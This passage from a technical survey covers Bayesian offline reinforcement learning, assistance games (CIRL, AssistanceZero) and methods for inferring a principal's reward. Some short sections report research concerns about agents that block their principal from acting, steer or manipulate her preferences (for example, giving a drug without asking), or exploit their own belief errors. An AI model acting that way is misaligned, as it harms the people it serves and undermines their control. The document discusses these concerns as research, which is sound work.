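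In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) used data generated by random neural networks to test how well practical methods make joint predictions. Some popular Bayesian deep-learning methods predicted single outcomes well but predicted several outcomes together badly, and performance in later decisions depended on the quality of the joint predictions. A designer who validates an ensemble on one-step accuracy alone could therefore choose one that is useless for planning exploration.

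### Posterior information loss

To use any of these bounds, a designer has to know how wrong the posterior is. Most offline studies, including the one on NEUBAY, avoid the question by choosing their settings with online trials. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to do without them. Their measure is the posterior information loss, or PIL:

$$\mathcal{I}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P(\theta \mid D)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho^*_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(r,s' \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(r,s' \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

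Here $P^*$ is the real environment and $P_\theta$ is a model drawn from the posterior. The distribution $\rho^*_\pi$ covers the states and actions that policy $\pi$ would reach in the real environment, weighted toward early ones because errors there affect everything that follows.

Regret in this setting is the difference in real expected return between the best possible policy and the Bayes-optimal policy for the learned posterior. If $R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, which is the largest regret possible, then

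$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; 2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi \sqrt{1 - \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathcal{I}^\pi}{1-\gamma}\Big)}$$

The proof starts by showing that the regret is at most twice the largest gap, over all policies, between predicted and real return. That gap depends on how much predicted histories differ from real ones. The difference adds up over the steps of a history, which explains the division by $1-\gamma$. The table gives the bound as a multiple of $R_{\max}$.

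| Largest PIL of any policy | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.59 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

A value above 1 is uninformative, since regret cannot exceed its maximum. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice in robotics, the loss has to be below about 0.003 for the bound to be informative.

For models that predict a Gaussian with known noise, the PIL is the sum of model error and predictive variance, each divided by twice the noise variance. Model error is the squared difference between the ensemble's average prediction and the true mean, and predictive variance is the variance of the members' predictions around their average. Suppose two models predict 1 and 3, the true mean is 2.5 and the noise variance is 1. The average prediction is 2, so model error contributes $0.25/2 = 0.125$, predictive variance contributes $1/2 = 0.5$, and the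 PIL is 0.625.

The bound is also demanding. If the average prediction of a single quantity is off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and the ensemble's spread matches that error, the PIL is 0.01. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound then gives no guarantee, even though most engineers would call the model excellent. The PIL is more useful for comparing settings than for certifying a policy.

### Choosing settings from the data alone

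Fellows and colleagues build two methods on this measure. SOReL (Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning) trains an ensemble of world models and then a recurrent policy inside them, much as RL² does in generated worlds. It chooses its settings in this order:

1. Choose the settings for the models and the ensemble that give the lowest PIL, on condition that model error and predictive variance are about equal.
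2. Train policies inside the ensemble with various learning settings.
3. Run each policy in models drawn from the ensemble, and keep the one with the highest median return.
4. Use that median as a forecast of the real return, and the spread of returns as a sign of how far to trust it.

The condition in the first step is essential because minimising the PIL alone can favour an ensemble that is wrong and overconfident. If both models in the example above predicted 2, the model error would still be 0.125, but the variance would be 0 and the PIL would fall from 0.625 to 0.125. In a well-calibrated posterior, the true value is distributed like another draw, so the average squared error should be about equal to the variance.

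TOReL (Tuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning) applies the same idea to other offline methods, including those without a world model. It trains an ensemble only to rank settings for these methods. The policies they learn are not Bayes-optimal for the ensemble, so Fellows and colleagues expect the ensemble's forecasts to correlate with real returns but don't expect them to be accurate.

### Where the estimate and the bound part ways

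The bound covers model error in the states that policies would reach, taking the worst case over every policy. But nobody can measure that error in states without data, so Fellows and colleagues estimate it on the dataset.

Suppose the log in the two-arm example contains only pulls of the known arm. Every hypothesis predicts their outcomes perfectly, so model error and variance are both zero on the log, whether the agent gives the good hypothesis a probability of 0.50, 0.45 or 0. If the unknown arm is good and the agent's belief is 0.50, a policy that always pulls it has a true PIL of 0.29. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then twice the maximum regret, while the estimate from the log would imply zero regret.

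Fellows and colleagues answer that the models in an ensemble should make different predictions where data are scarce, so predicted returns will vary widely if a policy goes there. This protects against policies that stray too far from the data, as long as the predictions do differ. It doesn't help with a policy that explores too little. An agent that stays with the known arm earns the same in every model, so SOReL would forecast its return exactly and with full confidence, even though the agent could be missing a better arm.

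In a second theorem, expected regret shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/((1-\gamma)N)}$ for a model with $d$ parameters and a large number $N$ of recorded steps. The theorem assumes that averages over the data converge to averages over the policy's own distribution of states and actions, as they would if the data came from that distribution. This nearly assumes away the main difficulty of offline learning. Fellows and colleagues instead consider the strictest assumption to be that one of the models matches the real environment. They relax it in a further result, but regret then includes a term that no amount of data removes.

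### Tests of SOReL and TOReL

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on five simulated tasks, using datasets they had collected to have broad coverage, so the estimate and the bound should have been closer than usual. They trained with increasing amounts of data, three times for each amount, and compared forecast returns with real ones. The forecasts followed the real returns closely once model error and variance were in balance. With little data on the simulated cheetah, model error and variance were out of balance, which correctly indicated that the forecast was unreliable. On the hopping robot, they were in balance, but the predicted returns stayed widely spread.

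Fellows and colleagues compared SOReL with fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's value from logs. SOReL's forecasts were off by 120 on average for the cheetah and 70 for the hopper, while those from fitted Q-evaluation were off by 470 and 550. The cheetah figures exclude datasets for which SOReL's own check had failed. More importantly for Bayesian agents, the errors were measured on agents that could not adapt. Fitted Q-evaluation can't handle policies that depend on history, so Fellows and colleagues reset the recurrent network's memory to zero at every step. They also kept the model and ensemble settings fixed as the datasets grew, rather than repeating the first step of the procedure each time.

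Tests of TOReL covered four existing offline methods and eight datasets, for 28 combinations in all. In 18 of them, forecasts and real returns had a strong, statistically significant positive correlation. The correlation varied widely between methods. For ReBRAC, which learns without a world model, it was between 0.78 and 0.98 on seven of the eight datasets. For IQL, which also learns without one, it was 0.32 or lower on six. For MOReL on one walking dataset, it was −0.53, so a higher forecast tended to go with a worse policy.

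On the five datasets where Fellows and colleagues compared them, the settings chosen by TOReL did at least as well as those chosen by four standard evaluation methods. They also found that a tuning method using online trials needed between 5,000 and 36,000 steps in the real environment to match TOReL's settings for ReBRAC on four datasets, and on a fifth it had not matched them by the end of the test. Avoiding those steps is worthwhile when they would involve a robot or a patient. But ReBRAC, like the other three algorithms tested with TOReL, chooses actions from the current state alone, so the tests don't show whether the same forecasts would lead to good settings for an agent that has to explore.

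## What changes when the unknown is the principal's objective?

The agents described so far learned from rewards, which they received as they acted or found in logs and simulators. The route planner on the commuter's phone has no rewards to learn from. It can still plan over beliefs, as in a BAMDP, but it can learn what she wants only by relying on a model of how she acts.

### Two players with one reward

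*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version of this problem, the hidden-goal MDP. At the start of each episode, the principal picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The agent sees the state of the world and everything the principal does, but not the goal. The two take turns acting, and all rewards are defined from the principal's point of view. The principal follows a fixed policy, which need not be good.

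*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats the principal as a second player instead of as part of the environment. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In the cooperative version, now usually called an assistance game, both players receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the principal's action $a^H$, the agent's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that describes the principal's objective. Both know the prior over $\theta$, but only the principal knows its value. She benefits if the agent understands her objective, so she has a reason to teach the agent about it.

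Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a principal values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items in any combination, and then the agent makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5. After seeing two staples, the agent estimates $\theta$ at 0.25 and makes 90 more.

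At $\theta = 0.49$ this is a mistake, because 90 staples are worth 45.9 and 50 of each item are worth 50. She should make one of each, which loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the agent's. In the optimal solution she does this whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the agent responds by making 50 of each. This raises the expected total only slightly, from 69.0 to about 69.3.

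Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a principal who steers a robot around a grid to show it where the rewards are. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better later if the principal chose a route that suited the robot's method of inference than if she collected the most reward. The simulated principal knew that method, which a real one might not.

### Evidence without rewards

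Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. In this reduction, a coordinator sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator chooses the agent's action and gives the principal a table with one action for each possible $\theta$. The principal takes the action listed for her own $\theta$, and the coordinator observes it. Because $\theta$ is the only private information, an optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and the agent's belief about $\theta$.

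This POMDP is far easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but still hard. With three actions and ten possible objectives, the coordinator has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ tables to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that exact algorithms can therefore solve only very small games. It also notes that the solution is optimal only if the principal always picks the best action.

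The reduction also assumes that the players agreed on their strategies beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who must learn their strategies over $T$ repeated rounds. Its algorithms earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint policy would have earned, minus a loss that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so this loss shrinks towards zero when averaged over the rounds. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction.

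Most practical systems fix a model of the principal and look for the agent's best response to it, which is an ordinary POMDP. The model $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each of her actions if her objective is $\theta$. If the dynamics are known, the agent updates its belief by

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

In a BAMDP, the likelihood $P_\theta(s', r \mid s,a)$ includes the reward $r$. When the unknown is the principal's objective, a model of the principal replaces $r$ in the likelihood.

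In the example of the commuter who walks to work, the planner might start with equal odds that she enjoys walking or only wants to arrive early. If its model gives her a 0.9 probability of walking in the first case and 0.1 in the second, its belief that she enjoys walking rises to 0.9 when it sees her walk. If the model allows for doubts about the timetable and raises the 0.1 to 0.6, the belief rises only to 0.6.

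In the two-arm example, an agent that overestimated the unknown arm discovered its error when the arm failed. If the planner wrongly sends the commuter on long walks, it observes only her reaction, which it interprets with the same model that caused the mistake. The planner can still correct its belief if that model allows for complaints. But if it treats her silence as approval, more evidence can make it more certain of the wrong objective.

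Some forms of assistance still need little planning. Fern and colleagues consider an agent that offers one helpful action at a time and earns a bonus of 1 whenever the principal accepts. They assume that she acts well unaided, always accepts useful help and loses nothing from useless offers. Under these assumptions, an agent that offers the action most likely to help earns, on average, at most the entropy of the goal distribution (in bits) less than an agent that knows the goal. If the goal is one of 1,024 equally likely folders, the difference is at most ten bonuses. The agent doesn't have to explore because the principal's ordinary actions reveal her goal.

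### Learning and acting as one problem

Planning matters more when gathering information reduces the agent's reward. Suppose the agent is arranging a trip and assigns equal probability to the principal preferring the train or the plane. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 4. The agent also doesn't know whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat, where a correct guess adds 0.5, or whether she likes ferries, which don't serve this route. Each question subtracts 1 because it interrupts her.

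| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 7 + 0.25 = 7.25 |
| Ask about train or plane | 10 + 0.25 − 1 = 9.25 |
| Ask all three questions | 10 + 0.5 − 3 = 7.50 |

An agent solving the assistance game asks only the first question. If she can't reply for an hour, it can book the hotel, which she needs either way. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that the train will sell out in that hour. Waiting without a ticket would then lose $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 6 = 1.2$ on average. Since the agent expects to know more later, it should pay a fee of 0.5 for a refundable ticket to keep the option open.

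A system that infers the reward function first and optimises it afterwards doesn't book the hotel while it is learning, and it stops asking questions once it starts to book. If it chooses questions by how much they reveal about her preferences, all three are equally good. De Peuter and Kaski criticise two-phase methods on the same grounds in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. They credit a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and co-authors with the point that an assistance agent can reduce its uncertainty where its decisions require it.

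Learning the reward separately still has advantages. People can inspect a learned reward function and reuse it, so the seat question would be worth asking over five or more trips. An assistance agent that plans over all those trips would also ask it, but it would have to solve a larger problem.

### AssistanceZero

Because of the computation required, researchers long studied assistance games only in toy problems with fewer than 20 possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with about $10^{400}$. An agent helps a principal build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the principal sees the plan of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

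AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the tree-search system that mastered chess and Go. Its network reads the history and has four outputs: a probability for each of the agent's possible actions, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block at every location in the finished house, and a prediction of the principal's next action. The search uses them as follows:

1. Choose an action for the agent, favouring those with high estimated value or few previous visits.
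2. Draw the principal's action from the network's prediction and work out the next state.
3. Run the network on the longer history, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a new history, then use the estimate of future reward for everything after it.

BAMCP would sample one complete house per simulation and keep it fixed. AssistanceZero instead uses its network to update the belief at every simulated step. The simulator contains the real house plan during training, so the network's predictions can be compared with it.

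Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't search, but it barely helped. Most blocks an untrained agent places are wrong, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. They also compared AssistanceZero with an agent trained to imitate a human assistant. The table gives results on houses outside the training set, with two simulated principals.

| Agent | Simulated principal | House completed (%) | Principal's actions | Built by agent (%) |
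|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Imitates people | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | Imitates people | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | Imitates people | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| None | Imitates people and plans | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Imitation of a human assistant | Imitates people and plans | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | Imitates people and plans | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

The best version of PPO received rewards only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game, and that such an agent could gain by stopping the principal from acting so that it can do the work itself.

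Switching off the search after training did not worsen AssistanceZero's performance, so the network had learned to act well without it. In a separate test, removing the agent's memory reduced its share of the house from 25.2 per cent to slightly below zero, because the agent could no longer learn from what the principal had done.

The simulated principals came from only 18 recorded sessions with five people. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried principals trained purely to maximise reward. These finished nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while people finished 80 per cent. The principal that combined imitation with planning finished 75 per cent and predicted people's actions much better than the reward-maximising ones did.

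The agents were then tested with 16 people, who each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation agent and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitation agent 1.7 and the human assistant 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it could infer the right height and remove the other excess blocks.

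The comparison with imitation doesn't isolate the benefit of planning under uncertainty, because the imitation policy's examples of assistance came from nine sessions with one expert, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated principal as often as its designers chose. The two players could communicate only by building, so the study provides little evidence about when an agent would ask a question.

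### Advice without previous data

AssistanceZero learns about people in general before it meets its principal. De Peuter and Kaski consider an agent that has no earlier data on the principal and knows neither her objective nor her biases. The agent recommends an action, and she decides what to do. In their model, she first thinks of her own action, then switches to the recommended one with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to her. If she is fairly sensitive to the difference, she might accept advice that looks better by 2 units with probability 0.88 and advice that looks worse by 2 units with probability 0.12.

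The planner is a direct modification of BAMCP, which assumed a known reward function. To the agent, the principal's response to advice is part of the dynamics, so her biases are an unknown part of those dynamics. Her objective is an unknown reward function. Each simulation draws her biases and objective from the current belief, uses them to simulate her responses, and scores the results with the drawn reward function.

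BAMCP's shortcut of applying Bayes' rule only at the root still works, as long as the branches record only what the agent will observe. If they also recorded the simulated rewards, the planner would rely on evidence it will never get.

De Peuter and Kaski tested the method on simulated principals. One task was to manage stock for a business such as a bakery over 50 steps, with principals who overestimated or underestimated demand.

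| Method | Average reward over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Advice, with some decisions taken by the agent | 175.0 |
| Infer the objective, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| No help | 123.7 |
| Take over, knowing the true objective | 187.6 |

An agent that hands back control when unsure combines learning and acting, but it did no better than one that inferred the objective first; the improvement came from advising the principal. In the other task, planning a day of sightseeing, De Peuter and Kaski found that the advising agent's estimate of the objective was only slightly better than the alternatives. They attribute much of its success to the principal's ability to reject bad recommendations. But advice takes more of her time, and methods that took over from her did better when she could make only a few decisions herself.

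The planner and the simulated principals used the same model of how people respond to advice. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when this model is wrong, and that a perfect model of a real person is unlikely.

### Can the agent steer what it learns?

An agent that affects its principal's behaviour also affects its evidence about her objective. Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher, has argued that such an agent may therefore push her towards an objective that is easy to satisfy. Suppose the route planner assigns equal probability to the commuter wanting to walk and wanting to take the bus. Walking is worth 1 if she wants to walk, a crowded bus is worth 0.6 if she wants the bus, and the wrong choice is worth 0. The planner can ask a neutral question or a leading one that she will always answer with "walk".

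| Question | Average score if the planner takes her answer at face value | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leading | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A planner rewarded according to the first column should ask the leading question. Shah replies that an agent playing an assistance game maximises the second column. The principal's objective is fixed before the agent acts, and the agent knows that a leading question gets the same answer whichever objective the principal has, so the answer doesn't change its belief. The agent cannot expect its actions to move its belief in a chosen direction, just as it cannot when pulling an unknown arm.

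Armstrong replied that a fixed objective can still reward behaviour that looks like steering. A patient may want an operation only if she consents to it, which gives an agent that serves her a reason to obtain her consent. People may also not know their own objectives. Suppose a person would refuse an addictive drug if asked, but would request more after being given it. An agent that assumes she knows her own objective has to explain both the refusal and the request, and might conclude that she wants the drug only if she isn't asked first. Under that objective, the agent could do best by giving her the drug without asking.

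Shah accepted that updating over every possible reward function while assuming rational behaviour would probably be unsafe, and that assistance games don't come close to handling people who acquire new preferences. He claimed only that an optimal agent won't steer its learning, as judged by the prior and the model of behaviour in its own game. Designers still have to choose that prior and model well.

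The guarantee also requires the agent to update its belief by Bayes' rule. The trained transformers that Chen, Du and colleagues tested on bandits mostly did not do this, and an agent could exploit such errors by choosing actions that make its belief too confident. AssistanceZero has some protection because its estimates of future reward are trained on the real house plan. If manipulating its belief this way led to a worse house, those estimates would fall, at least with the simulated principal.

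### Helping without inferring an objective

Another response is to do without a belief about the objective. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an agent that maximises the principal's empowerment, meaning how much her actions affect what happens later:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s^+$ is a randomly chosen future state, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much her action reveals about it. If she picks one of two doors at random and each leads permanently to a different room, her choice gives one bit of information about $s^+$. If both doors are locked, it gives none, so the agent should unlock them, which it can do without knowing which room she wants.

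The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the principal. The proof assumes that she tends to choose better actions, that she can reach every state, and that her possible objectives are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee therefore applies to an average over possible objectives and may not hold for the one she has.

In tests with a simulated principal in the cooking game Overcooked, the empowerment agent outscored a reward-inferring agent on all three kitchen layouts. On one layout, the empowerment agent scored 91.3, a random agent scored 69.3, and the reward-inferring agent scored 39.2. Because the reward-inferring agent did worse than random there, it is a weak baseline, and the results mainly show how much poor inference can hurt performance. The paper includes no tests with real people.

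Empowerment can also conflict with what the principal wants. The paper gives the example of a couple who have fewer choices of holiday because they have a child. In the travel example, a principal who has decided on the train may want a cheap ticket that she can't change, even though it removes the option of flying. An assistance agent keeps both options open while it is unsure and gives one up when it learns which she prefers. An empowerment agent has no belief about her objective, so it has no basis for deciding when to give up an option.

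## How are posteriors over objectives approximated?

An assistance agent needs a belief about its principal's objective to decide when to give up an option. It can compute this belief exactly if the objective is one of a few known goals. But a reward function for a large environment can have thousands of unknown parameters, so agents usually have to approximate the belief. The evidence can be the principal's actions, a reward function she wrote, her choices between outcomes, or her instructions. Each kind of evidence needs its own likelihood, and if the likelihood is wrong, more computation won't correct the belief.

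### Inferring rewards from actions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over reward functions, such as one that expects most states to carry little reward. They assume that the principal is noisily rational, so she is more likely to choose an action if it has a higher value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

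Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected return, under reward function $R$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably she picks the best action. She chooses at random when $\alpha = 0$ and almost always picks the best action when $\alpha$ is large. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of this likelihood over all the actions the agent has observed.

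The route planner's earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for walking can come from this formula. Suppose the commuter knows that the buses are running normally. If she only wants to arrive early, waiting is worth 0.909 to her and walking 0.81. If she also gets 0.28 from the walk, walking is worth 1.09 and waiting 0.99. With $\alpha = 22$, she walks with probability 0.10 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so observing one walk raises the planner's belief that she enjoys walking from 0.5 to 0.90. With $\alpha = 5$, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, and raising the belief from 0.5 to 0.92 takes five observed walks.

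With only two hypotheses, the planner can calculate the posterior directly. A reward function with a separate number for every state has far too many possible values for that, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a slightly different reward function.
2. Check whether the current best policy is still optimal under the proposal, and if it isn't, update the policy.
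3. Accept the proposal if its posterior probability is higher. If it is only a third as probable as the current reward function, accept it with probability one third.

Over a long run, the algorithm visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. It needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the probability of the evidence cancels. The denominator of the likelihood depends on $R$, so it does not cancel. Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant, but *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the full sum, which is easy to compute when there are few actions.

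*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that random proposals are inefficient because the sampler rejects most large jumps, while small jumps produce a long series of nearly identical reward functions. Its method uses the gradient of the posterior to propose reward functions that are far from the current one but still probable.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that an agent that must choose one policy and will learn nothing more should optimise the posterior mean of the reward function. The posterior's spread therefore affects how an expected-reward maximiser acts only if the agent can learn more before it finishes acting.

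### When two objectives predict the same behaviour

Suppose the planner considers two explanations for the commuter's walks. She may enjoy walking, or she may dislike it but wrongly believe that buses hardly ever run. If both explanations give each walk a probability of 0.9, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the odds between them are still the prior odds after a thousand walks. The right response still differs, because in the second case the planner should tell her about the buses.

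Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a decision procedure $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. Every such pair has a reversed pair, $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ responds to any reward function as $p$ would respond to its negative. The two pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation. For example, someone who pursues $R$ as well as possible acts exactly like someone who pursues $-R$ as badly as possible. Even complete knowledge of a person's policy is therefore not enough to determine which pair describes her.

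A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and reversing a pair takes only a few extra instructions. It is also simple to suppose that a person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that she wants to do exactly what she does. They argue, without a full proof, that any realistic account of human biases is more complex than these, so a simplicity prior would favour the wrong explanations. The argument holds only for reasonable programming languages, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is the shortest program.

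People can infer what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, and that an agent needs some of these built in. Asking the commuter whether she likes walking would help only if the planner assumes something about how she answers, such as that she is usually honest.

Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the reversed pair. If the assumption is exactly right, unlimited data lead to a reward function that ranks all policies as the true one does. Skalse and Abate (2022) found in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an error in $\alpha$ does no harm with unlimited data. If the agent assumes an $\alpha$ twice the true value, it infers rewards half as large, which rank policies in the same order. The stricter assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no misspecification,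 according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Errors about the principal's discount factor or the dynamics can do far more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that even a tiny error about either one makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. At that distance, the two functions can be almost unrelated.

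Suppose the planner assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the commuter's real discount factor is 0.89. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and add $0.90\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. With a discount factor of 0.90, these additions cancel along any route, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state. They don't change the behaviour the planner expects, so it cannot use its data to rule them out. With the real discount factor of 0.89, $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is left over for every move. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 at some state, entering that state appears to be worth 10, more than anything the commuter actually cares about.

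These are worst-case results, and a prior that makes rewards in the thousands unlikely would weaken this example. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions for similar reasons, but warn that the true function must still be in the set.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's hand-written reward function as evidence about the designer's objective, not as a complete statement of it. In the paper's example, an engineer expects a robot to cross dirt and grass. She writes a reward function for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and it works well on her training map. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered.

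The method assumes that she chose a reward function that leads to good behaviour on the training map. Let $w$ be the weights she really puts on features such as grass and lava, and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down. Let $\phi(v)$ be the average features of the robot's routes on the training map if it optimises weights $v$. The likelihood is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \phi(\tilde w)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w^\top \phi(v)}\,dv$$

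where $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. On a map without lava, no route touches any, whatever she writes. The lava weight in $w$ is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $Z$, and the robot's posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. It learns that she dislikes grass, but nothing about lava.

The normalising constant $Z(w)$ corrects for objectives that give every route a high score. Suppose the designer could have written only two reward functions, and $\beta = 1$. Under objective A, the reward function she chose produces behaviour worth 1, and the other produces behaviour worth 0. Under objective B, both behaviours are worth 5. Without $Z$, her choice would count as about 55 times more likely under B. Dividing by $Z$ gives her choice a probability of 0.73 under A and 0.5 under B, so it is evidence for A.

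Computing the normalizing constant $Z$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer could have written. With 50 weights and ten possible values for each, there are $10^{50}$ such functions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the corresponding sum covers only the available actions. $Z$ also depends on $w$, so it doesn't cancel when a sampler compares two objectives.

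Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways to approximate the integral. The first replaces it with a sum over a random sample of reward functions, plus the objective under consideration. The second replaces it with an integral over possible routes, which amounts to running the stated reward function on the training map, treating the result as $\beta$ demonstrations by the designer, and applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

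### Planning around the lava

A posterior that accurately represents uncertainty about the reward for lava does not by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose a lava cell gives a reward of −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and each step gives a reward of −1. The direct route takes six steps and crosses one lava cell, while the detour takes eight steps.

| How the robot scores a route | Direct route | Detour |
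|---|---|---|
| Stated reward, with lava at 0 | −6 | −8 |
| Average over the posterior | −6 | −8 |
| Worst case over the posterior | −16 | −8 |

Averaging over the sampled objectives gives lava a value of 0, so the robot drives through it, as it would if it took the stated reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the worst case among the samples.

The planner chooses the worst sampled objective separately for each step, which is more cautious than choosing one for the whole route. With several unfamiliar kinds of terrain, a worst case for the whole route works only if a single sample gives low values to all of them. Taking the worst case at each step works if each kind gets a low value in at least one sample, so it is more robust to a poor approximation of the posterior.

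Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer happens to encode one option with all its features at zero, that option is worth 0 under every objective, so the robot will choose it unless another option is better under all of them. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the robot's average features on the training map.

In simulations, the robot entered lava much less often than one that optimised the stated reward, even when it had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements per cell. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the robot that optimised the stated reward. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels with a reward that was linear in the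 raw measurements. The designer was also simulated, so the tests don't show how well the likelihood describes real people's mistakes.

The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. She could also supply more evidence at the start, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), where she writes a separate reward function for each training environment and the method combines them into one posterior, using the same likelihood. If one of those environments contains lava, the posterior can reflect how she values it.

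### Faster inference from comparisons

Comparisons between outcomes avoid most of this computation. If the principal watches two trajectories, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, a common model of her choice is

$$P(\tau_i \text{ preferred to } \tau_j \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. The denominator has only two terms, and the agent can calculate both without solving a planning problem.

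Bayesian REX, which Daniel Brown and co-authors introduced in 2020, uses this likelihood with a neural network. The earlier layers turn a trajectory into a short list of features $\Phi(\tau)$, and the last layer computes the total reward as $w^\top \Phi(\tau)$. Bayesian REX trains the earlier layers, then freezes them and samples only $w$. Each trajectory's features no longer change, so the agent computes them once, and testing another $w$ takes only a few multiplications. Brown and co-authors reported drawing 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

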